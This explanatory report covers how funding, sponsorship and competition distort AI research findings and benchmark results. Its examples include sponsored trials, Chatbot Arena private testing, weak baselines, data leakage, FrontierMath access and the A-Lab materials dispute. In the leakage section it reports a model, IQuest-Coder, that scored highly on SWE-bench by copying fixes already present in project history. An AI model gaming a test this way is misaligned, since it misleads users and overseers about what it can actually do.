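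Reviewers who preferred the AI-assisted proposals do not seem to have made an obvious mistake. NIH projects with heavy AI use in their summaries produced about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but the number of highly cited papers did not increase significantly. That might satisfy a funder that wants steady output, but one that wants discoveries should worry that its reviewers are choosing proposals similar to those they chose last year.

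### Does mentioning AI improve a proposal's chances?

No published study appears to compare the success rates of similar grant proposals with and without AI, but many people assume that including it helps, much as "nano" once attracted investors. One of Galanos's interviewees, an oceanographer who had recently taken up machine learning, said he was riding a wave of credibility that made it easier to get money for far-fetched work. He also thought many funders mistakenly believed that machine learning could simply produce the solution to a problem.

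The closest evidence covers projects that had already won grants. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to sort 58,746 NIH projects from 2025 and found that 15.9% made substantial use of AI. These projects received 13.4% larger awards on average, which the researchers call a funding premium. Enthusiasm for AI may explain the difference, but AI projects may also need more computing or bigger teams, or be more common in programmes that make large awards.

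The 15.9% isn't enough to tell whether proposing to use AI helps applicants, because it leaves out rejected proposals. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 proposals and funds 200, of which 32 use AI. If 100 of the 1,000 proposals used AI, their success rate was 32%, well above the average of 20%. If 250 did, their success rate was about 13%, and AI either was a disadvantage or attracted weaker proposals. SNSF, the Swiss national research funder, found a large increase in AI-related grants from 2011 to 2024, but its count also leaves out rejected proposals.

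Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 grant announcements by American civilian agencies from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Only nine programmes had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. General criteria such as technical merit still applied, so a good reviewer could have asked how often a proposed system would fail, but an applicant who didn't address this would seldom have broken a rule.

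Funders could use their own files to find out whether they favour AI proposals. They would need to classify rejected and successful proposals in the same way and compare applicants with similar records in the same programme. If AI proposals did better, the funder could check whether the funded AI projects had delivered what they promised as often as other funded projects.

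## Does industry money change what AI research finds?

AI companies sell the systems that their researchers study, which public agencies seldom do, so studies that the companies pay for may suffer from sponsorship bias. The best evidence on such bias comes from medicine, because researchers usually declare who paid for a clinical trial, and trials of similar drugs tend to measure similar outcomes.

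### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined the existing research on industry sponsorship in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

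Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for overall conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

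The reviewers did not find that careless methods explained the difference. Reviewers normally check whether a trial assigned patients at random, hid the assignments in advance, kept track of patients who dropped out, and reported the outcomes it had planned to report, and sponsored studies did no worse on any of these. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

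A trial can pass all these checks and still favour the sponsor. The company may compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or choose an outcome on which the drug is likely to do well. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was no validated way to detect "these subtle but systematic biases".

Sponsored trials may also get more favourable results because they test better drugs, since companies usually pay for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well. The Cochrane reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of published studies can support. But they also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with those studies' own results. Better drugs would not explain this mismatch, because they should improve the results and the conclusions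 together. The mismatch is probably the review's best evidence of bias in sponsored studies, although it rests on only six papers.

The pattern varies with the kind of research. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covers hand surgery, reports positive main results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, the pattern partly reverses. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies that industry had not sponsored. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

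How much a company wants an accurate result depends on how it will use that result. A drug company deciding whether to pay for human trials will lose money if its animal studies are too optimistic, while an academic may need a striking result to get published. Similarly, an AI developer has good reason to want accurate tests when deciding whether a model is ready for customers, and less reason when advertising it.

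### How much AI research has industry ties

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP, a leading conference, where it averaged 35%, compared with 18% at workshops.

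Bosten and Kleinberg call every such paper a conflict of interest, whether or not the tie affected the work. Their count includes papers on grammar that could hardly affect a company's sales, and it leaves out university researchers who received company money but listed only their university. Other fields commonly require authors to declare such ties, but the association behind the main NLP conferences did not.

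*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) counted funding instead of employment, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% of the papers acknowledged money from industry, 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit money, and the rest named no funder. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

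Some of their other figures make industry funding look more important than it was. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding. These percentages are each group's h-index (the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by the number of papers in the group. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, and a paper with other funding needed 893. They also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation, and the share of variation is its square, which is less than 2%.

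The title of their paper also mentions "greater insularity", meaning that industry-funded papers tend to cite each other. They did so about two percentage points more than average, but papers with public funding, and papers with none, favoured their own group even more.

Citation counts don't show whether industry-funded papers are right, because researchers often cite a paper when they use the tool it introduced, such as PyTorch, the machine-learning software Meta created. Citations do show whose work other researchers notice, so any bias in industry-funded papers would spread further than the same bias in papers few people read.

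### Do AI products score better when the seller pays?

Many products have no published results to compare. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 173 AI products that companies could sell in Europe for reading medical images. As of March 2023, they found at least one paper for 66% of the products. They judged 45% of the 421 newer papers to be independent of the seller, down from 49% in an earlier review, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

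Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024) made one of the few direct comparisons by funder in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*. They combined studies of commercial programs that look for broken bones in X-rays, and compared the four with industry funding to the eleven without it.

| Funding | Fractures the program found (95% confidence interval) | Patients without fractures it correctly cleared (95% confidence interval) |
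|---|---|---|
| Industry | 94% (89–97%) | 86% (83–90%) |
| Other or none | 89% (82–94%) | 90% (87–93%) |

In the funded studies, the programs missed fewer fractures but raised more false alarms than in the other studies. The percentage of fractures detected and the percentage of healthy bones correctly cleared add up to 180 in the funded studies and 179 in the others. This is consistent with the programs being equally good at telling broken bones from healthy ones but flagging images more readily in the funded studies. A seller might prefer this balance, since a missed fracture sounds worse than a false alarm. But the confidence intervals overlap, and Husarek and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

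The two groups of studies also used different tests. Two of the unfunded studies, and none of the funded ones, checked the programs against CT scans, which can reveal fractures that do not show on an X-ray. The programs found only 42% of the fractures in one of these studies and 72% in the other, so the harder test probably explains part of the gap. Two studies are too few to tell whether companies avoid CT scans because their products would score worse, which would itself be a form of sponsorship bias, or whether the sponsored researchers simply had no CT scans.

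Trials of insomnia software offer another comparison, although the software delivers a standard course of therapy and is not necessarily AI. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) rated company involvement in 23 articles on a five-point scale, from none to a team made up entirely of company staff. Patients' insomnia scores were no better in trials with closer ties to the developer, but those trials more often had weaker methods. This is almost the opposite of the Cochrane result. However, only nine of the articles reported any tie to a developer, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect on the scores.

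A study's purpose may affect its findings more than who paid for it. *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs* covers programs that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It compares 40 studies by people designing a program with 13 that evaluated one for clinical use. The measure was the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.88 in the design studies and 0.75 in the clinical ones. The design studies more often used collections of X-rays that could bias the result, which a university team with no company money could do too.

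Giving competing products the same test avoids many of these problems. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* ran the products on one set of X-rays and checked their answers against a laboratory test. Six products did as well as an expert doctor, and a seventh matched only a less experienced one. Most of the 12 did significantly worse on people who had previously had tuberculosis. A health ministry could use these results to choose a product without guessing how much each seller's own study had exaggerated.

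### Which questions get asked

Money can also influence research without making any single study wrong. The National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) records a workshop at which the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez described a very large drug trial that ended in 2011 with "pretty neutral" results. The investigators published them in a leading journal, but the sponsor had little or no interest in paying for further analysis. David Michaels, a public health professor, told the same workshop that the tobacco industry had sent doctors a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". Even if accurate, such a story would draw attention away from cigarettes.

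Social media research, which involves some of the same companies as AI, offers a more systematic example. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's disclosure rules appeared to cover.

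This definition is so broad that someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher would count as tied when studying Twitter. But the team also missed many payments. When they checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers by subject. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, such as experiments in which volunteers decide whether to pass on false headlines, but scarce in research on the platforms themselves. Research on the platforms is more likely to reveal any harm caused by their design. Even if every headline experiment were sound, a legislator who read the whole literature might learn more about careless users than about the software that chooses what they see.

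The study can't show that the companies caused this. They may have changed what researchers chose to study, or supported people who were already interested in users' behaviour. The team also didn't compare the findings of industry-tied and independent researchers on the same subject, so the study provides no evidence about whether those ties bias findings.

Interviews suggest that both influence and selection occur in AI. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks. The academics used companies' interest to pursue their own projects, but sometimes put the companies' goals first. They also tended to favour results that would apply across many uses and places, as technology firms do. This could leave gaps in knowledge about how reliable a system is in a particular hospital or office.

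Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that private funders' short deadlines and need for profit discourage long studies of what happens to patients. Such studies are rare. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* found 60 studies of products approved in Europe, of which 42 measured diagnostic accuracy, one examined treatment decisions, and none measured whether patients lived longer or better. But independent academics also have reasons to avoid a ten-year study, since they can measure accuracy in weeks with old scans. To blame industry money, researchers would have to show that independent teams study patients' outcomes more often.

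### Computing credits and closed models

Companies also support research by giving scientists credits for computing or for the companies' AI models. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited foundation models, which are general models that people adapt to many tasks. It recorded who funded each paper and whether the paper's main model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the numbers that determine its responses.

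Papers that acknowledged industry credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to feature an open-weight model than similar papers without credits. About 82% of papers with no identified funder featured one, and papers with public funding alone were 5 points more likely to do so. Donated hardware and supercomputer time were associated with slightly more use of open models. The difference makes sense because a scientist can run any model on a donated chip but can spend a company's credits only on what that company offers.

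The result for credits is fragile, partly because only 940 papers acknowledged them. When Trišović and Sivaloganathan limited the analysis to papers whose authors' countries they knew, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the result is also true almost by definition, since a scientist who accepts credits for OpenAI's models will probably use them, and might have chosen them without the credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan themselves had credits from OpenAI and funding from Microsoft, but still advised public funders not to treat credits as equivalent to other computing support.

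Studies are easier for other people to check when they use open-weight models. Suppose a paper reports that a model correctly sorted 95% of a hospital's referral letters. If the model is open-weight, a second team can download the same version, rerun it on the same letters and then try letters from another hospital. They can also examine the model's internal calculations when it makes a mistake. If the model is closed, they have to send the letters to the company's service, and the company may have changed or withdrawn the version used in the paper. If they get 88%, they may not be able to tell whether the first team made an error or the model changed.

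Even with open weights, the second team may be unable to rule out data leakage, in which the model saw the test material during training, because developers often release a model without its training data. Closed models can still be tested, and a hospital that plans to buy the company's service should test it, including any changes the company makes. The difficulty is greatest for scientists who want to know years later whether a published result was right.

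### The case for industry involvement

Some patterns that critics treat as signs of corporate influence may exist because companies do good research. They have more computing power than most universities, and their engineers know how to get the best from their own systems. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with an industry author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to extend a model instead of only using or mentioning it, after accounting for the funding the papers acknowledged. Google's researchers created BERT, a language model that many university scientists have used for free. Social media companies can run experiments across a whole platform, which outsiders cannot do without their permission. Industry-sponsored drug trials had better blinding, so excluding industry-funded studies would discard some of the most carefully run ones.

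Companies also choose whom to fund. If they pick laboratories that already write influential papers, industry-funded papers will get more citations even if the money changes nothing. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. If their conclusions about the company's products became more favourable, while those of similar colleagues who stayed at a university did not, this would be much better evidence of influence than a difference between two groups of papers. The researchers who moved might still have learned something inside the company that justified the change, so it would help if outsiders repeated some of the tests.

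Industry funding could bias the literature even if it changed no researcher's conclusions. Suppose five laboratories use an easy test on which an AI system scores 90%, and five use a harder one on which it scores 80%. If each publishes one paper a year, the average published score is 85%. A company then funds the first five, perhaps because it sincerely thinks their test is better, and they publish twice as much. The average rises to almost 87%, although no researcher has changed a method or an opinion. Readers would learn of the company's role from funding declarations, but they would have to compare the two tests to find out which score was closer to what customers will get.

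## How does competition distort published test results?

AI companies publish many of the best-known test results themselves, so they can influence the published record without funding other people's research. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that people used to compare AI models mainly through peer-reviewed papers, but now mainly use press releases and company blog posts, which highlight results on selected benchmarks. A few more points on one of these benchmarks may win a customer or an investor. Academics compete for conference places and jobs, and high scores help them too.

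### The best of ten

A developer might have ten versions of a model, each with a long-run average score of 50 points. Any single test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, because some sets of questions happen to suit a model better than others. Each version has about a 16% chance of scoring above 53, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 82%. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect a best score of 50 + 1.54 × 3, or about 54.6.

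If the developer publishes only that score, readers will overestimate the model by 4.6 points. A rival that tests only one version of an equally good model can expect a score of 50, and will look worse until it starts testing ten versions too. Competition can therefore spread the practice even among companies that dislike it.

The versions usually differ in quality as well as luck. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 3, the highest scorer of ten will average about 56.5 on the test and have a true score of about 53.3 on average. Half of the apparent gain is a real improvement, which is a good reason to test many versions. A fresh test of the winner would remove the other half, which is due to luck.

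A dispute of this kind broke out in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had tested many unreleased models there without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

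The team secretly submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much luck could affect the ratings. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps the higher of two scores benefits from noise. Arena's better argument was that early luck matters less over time, because a model keeps receiving votes after its release. Arena estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions has an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which shrinks further as votes accumulate. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of contests.

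Singh and colleagues had simulated a far larger gain. Their paper gives it as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how widely the simulated versions differ, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because the team did not have the private scores, and without them outsiders cannot tell how much Meta or Google gained.

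Arena also said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that the policy was open to any developer, and that Arena only publishes scores for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison found an early version of this reply disappointing because it did not address companies picking the best of dozens of scores and quietly withdrawing the rest. Arena later planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

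Fresh votes from users cannot correct every distortion in Arena's rankings. In April 2025, Arena's second-ranked model was an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower once Arena tested it. The high rating was probably accurate for the experimental model, but customers could not get it.

Both sides of the dispute had a stake in it. The paper discloses that several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared there too rarely. Arena was defending its own product. Neither side disputes that developers could test many versions and reveal the score of only one, and that agreement is therefore more useful than either side's estimates.

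### Beating a slow opponent

A developer can also make a system look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. The best-known study of such weak baselines in scientific AI concerns the equations for moving fluids, such as air flowing over a wing. Conventional programs solve these equations by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answers faster.

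McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, argued that many of these comparisons were unfair. Researchers often compared a fast, approximate network with a slow, highly accurate run of the conventional program, which would also be faster on a coarser grid. The same kind of comparison could show the conventional program running a thousand times faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one. A fair comparison has to match the two methods on accuracy or running time and use an efficient conventional method.

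McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional method. Of these, 60 broke at least one rule for fair comparison, 14 seemed fair, and two were doubtful. They then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won in seven. The most cited article had reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than the conventional method, but against the stronger baseline it was only seven times faster. Another network, reported as 12 times faster, turned out to be between 35 and 500 times slower.

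McGreivy and Hakim used their own judgment about which baselines were strong. The ten articles whose comparisons they reran are not a random sample, since they mostly chose highly cited articles on simpler problems. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and anyone with the relevant skills can repeat the comparisons. The review covers articles available by April 2023 in one small area, so it does not measure how often AI researchers use weak baselines today.

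McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that failures were going unreported. As with the candidate-gene studies of depression, hardly any had been published. Only four of the 82 articles that compared speeds reported that the conventional method was better. McGreivy and Hakim then examined 60 articles about a different kind of network, which experts already knew to be slower than conventional methods. Only five mentioned relative speed in their abstracts, compared with 61 of the 76 articles with favourable results. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 76 included only articles that reported a comparison of speed. Stronger evidence is that only seven of the 60 mentioned relative speed anywhere, though some of those researchers may have been interested in something other than speed.

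The causes of flattering comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim list include machine-learning researchers' unfamiliarity with the best conventional methods, a sincere wish to find uses for machine learning, and careers that depend on its being useful. Their data cannot separate these causes, because a researcher who doesn't know about the fastest conventional method will publish the same comparison as one who knows about it and leaves it out.

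Comparisons between language models are also less reliable when developers copy competitors' scores from other reports, because readers can't tell whether a three-point gap comes from the models or from differences in how the test was run. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of their competitors' scores, and in eight they had rerun the competing models under one set of conditions. Copying doesn't always favour the new model, since a competitor's published score may itself be the best of several. Sometimes a developer has to copy because it has no access to the other model.

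### When the answers leak

A system can also score well because its training data contained information about the test cases. Suppose researchers have three scans from each of 1,000 patients and randomly sort the scans into a training set and a test set. Many patients will have scans in both. The system may learn to recognise a patient's anatomy instead of the disease, and its score will then overstate how well it would perform at a hospital whose patients are all new to it.

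*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) drew attention to how common data leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 articles that reported leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals are not error rates, because the papers were not sampled at random. The list could have grown because leakage became more common or because more people looked for it.

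For their own case study, Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars. In four papers, researchers had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four papers had errors. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the data using the training and test sets together, which let information about the test cases into the training. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

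Test answers can leak to language models in new ways. Developers train the models on much of the public internet, where people discuss test questions and post solutions. An AI agent may also find answers during the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software faults. The test was apparently set up wrongly, so each project's history included later changes, and the model copied fixes that human programmers had already made. An outside developer noticed this only after the score had attracted wide attention.

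A company can gain a similar advantage by training on questions that resemble those in the test. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena. They then trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained with none won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a related test, while the version whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the leaderboard. But the model improved little on other tasks, so the experiment does show that a model can get much better at one kind of test without becoming much more useful for other work.

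### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

Keeping the questions secret is the safest protection against leakage, but somebody has to pay for writing them. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but the agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the funding publicly. Epoch received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on the benchmark.

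Epoch then disclosed the funding but not what OpenAI had received for it. In January 2025, after complaints, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see them and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still completing. OpenAI would receive those 50 without the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models but could not share the problems with other developers unless OpenAI agreed. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch conceded that it should have told them and said that the agreement had not prevented it from doing so.

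In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on FrontierMath's problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this promise. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. Its engineers might notice that many problems concern number theory and collect more training material on that subject, or use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's competitors were not allowed to see the problems, so they could do neither.

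In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10%. OpenAI had allowed more computing, the two organisations used different sets of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, so the gap does not show that anyone cheated. But a customer who expected the December result would still have been disappointed.

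The benchmark also had errors unrelated to its funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Like the faulty answer keys in τ-bench, these errors probably lowered models' scores. But they might also help detect leakage, because a model that repeatedly gave the same strange wrong answers as the old key would probably have seen that key.

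### Accurate numbers in favourable words

Researchers use "spin" to mean wording that makes a result sound better than it is. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2023) looked for spin in 152 studies, published in 2018 and 2019, of machine-learning programs that predict whether a patient has or will develop a disease. In 21 of the abstracts, the developers recommended their program for everyday medical practice, but in 20 of those cases they had not tested it on patients from other places.

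Some of those programs may have worked well in other hospitals, but the researchers recommended them before anyone knew whether they did. A doctor who read only the abstract would not have realised this, even if every reported number was accurate.

Developers of general AI models often say that a new model is "state of the art". *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that this implies a significant lead on most tasks, whereas the evidence is often only a slightly higher average. For example, if one model beats another by 8 points on one test, loses by 1 point on six tests and ties on three, its average is 0.2 points higher. Its developer can truthfully claim the higher average, even though the model did worse on most of the tests.

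### Did a robot laboratory make new materials?

One long scientific dispute about AI was largely over the meaning of the word "new". *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Software chose recipes for compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which helps identify a powder by the pattern of angles at which it scatters X-rays. Other software interpreted the patterns and suggested a better recipe if the first had failed. The paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it had attempted.

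In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed all 41 materials, plus two that the Berkeley team had made with some human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misread the X-ray patterns in most cases. Some samples looked to them like mixtures of known compounds. A few were what the Berkeley team had said they were, but other chemists had already reported them.

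Leeman and colleagues' most important objection was that two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Two metals that each occupy their own fixed positions in a predicted crystal often share the same positions at random in a real sample, which chemists call disorder. X-ray diffraction may not distinguish these arrangements if the metals have similar numbers of electrons. The critics therefore wanted the Berkeley team to rule out known materials before announcing new ones.

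Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, had answered an early form of this criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he presented further data to show that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

*Nature* published the team's *Author Correction* in 2026. The team had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked the work. The team upheld 36 of 40 successes, classed the other four as inconclusive, and dropped one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. The success rate therefore fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). The team also said that readers had misinterpreted its description of the materials as novel, which meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to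 science".

The two groups disagree partly about definitions. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if the product is either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. The critics regard the disordered version as a known material in most cases, so a powder can count as a success for the A-Lab without being a discovery to a chemist. The groups also disagree about facts. The Berkeley team says that in all 36 cases the X-ray pattern makes sense only if the sample contains the intended compound, while the critics thought that known compounds explained many of the patterns at least as well.

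A later review of AI in laboratories, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), accepts the corrected figures as evidence that the A-Lab can run experiments and identify products automatically. That seems reasonable, and such automation is a considerable achievement. But the claim that made the work famous, that a robot had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science in less than three weeks, has not held up. Calling the compounds "novel" probably helped the paper attract attention, but nobody has shown that the team chose the word for that reason. The claim that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds" still appears in a summary under the abstract on one public copy of the corrected paper.

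### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Outsiders who rerun simple tests generally don't get much lower scores than developers published, which suggests that developers don't often invent or heavily inflate scores on these tests. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Every gap was smaller than three percentage points, and none was statistically significant. For the seven models whose developers had published their own score, the published figure was on average about one point higher, which could also be chance.

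A broader comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a larger gap. The project, by a research fellow, matched 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outside organisation had given the same model the same test. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. But only 15 benchmarks had enough data for cross-checking. Donahue (2026) presents the gap as upward bias in *About This Project*, though a gap can also arise if the two sides ran the test differently. The project's methods page, *How We Built This*, lists 27 problems that an audit found in the method. It also gives a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

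Running the same test in different ways can easily produce scores five points apart. In 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the difference to settings. Settings now make little difference on that test, according to Epoch AI, but they can matter a great deal when a model works as an agent.

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, give an extreme example. They ran the same downloadable model on 128 office tasks through two hosting companies and got scores of 26 and 62 out of 100. The first company accepted no more than four images per request, and some tasks needed 13. The second cut off long answers. Stenstrom and colleagues work for a company that sells AI to businesses, and they keep their tasks secret, so others cannot repeat the test. But a buyer can easily check whether a hosting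 service has these limits.

An outsider who reruns a test carelessly may accuse an honest developer of exaggeration. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and reproduced two of the scores that the developer, Z.ai, had published. On mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions, which tell the model how to format its answer. The scores were 5–10% lower without them.

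The larger discrepancies come from the choice of tests. When CAISI (2026) evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it again reproduced a score the developer had reported. The model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests in DeepSeek's report, but it performed like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests. The table shows some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek's model and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that had seemed equally good.

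| Test | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | Yes | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 44% | 60% |

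DeepSeek's model did badly on both tests with unpublished tasks, which might mean that leakage or heavy practice had raised its scores on some public tests. But it also did badly on the security test, which is public, so it may be weaker at certain kinds of work. The results do not show which explanation is right, or whether DeepSeek chose its tests because its model would score well on them.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But it is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor of American companies, and it has not released PortBench for others to check. A company that wants to use the model to translate programs would do best to try it on a few of its own programs.

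These comparisons suggest that a developer's score on a simple test is usually close to what a careful outsider would get. They also suggest that gaps of around five points are common enough on other tests to matter when two models have similar scores. Rerunning the tests a developer chose will not reveal the tests it left out.

### Mistakes that survive honest checking

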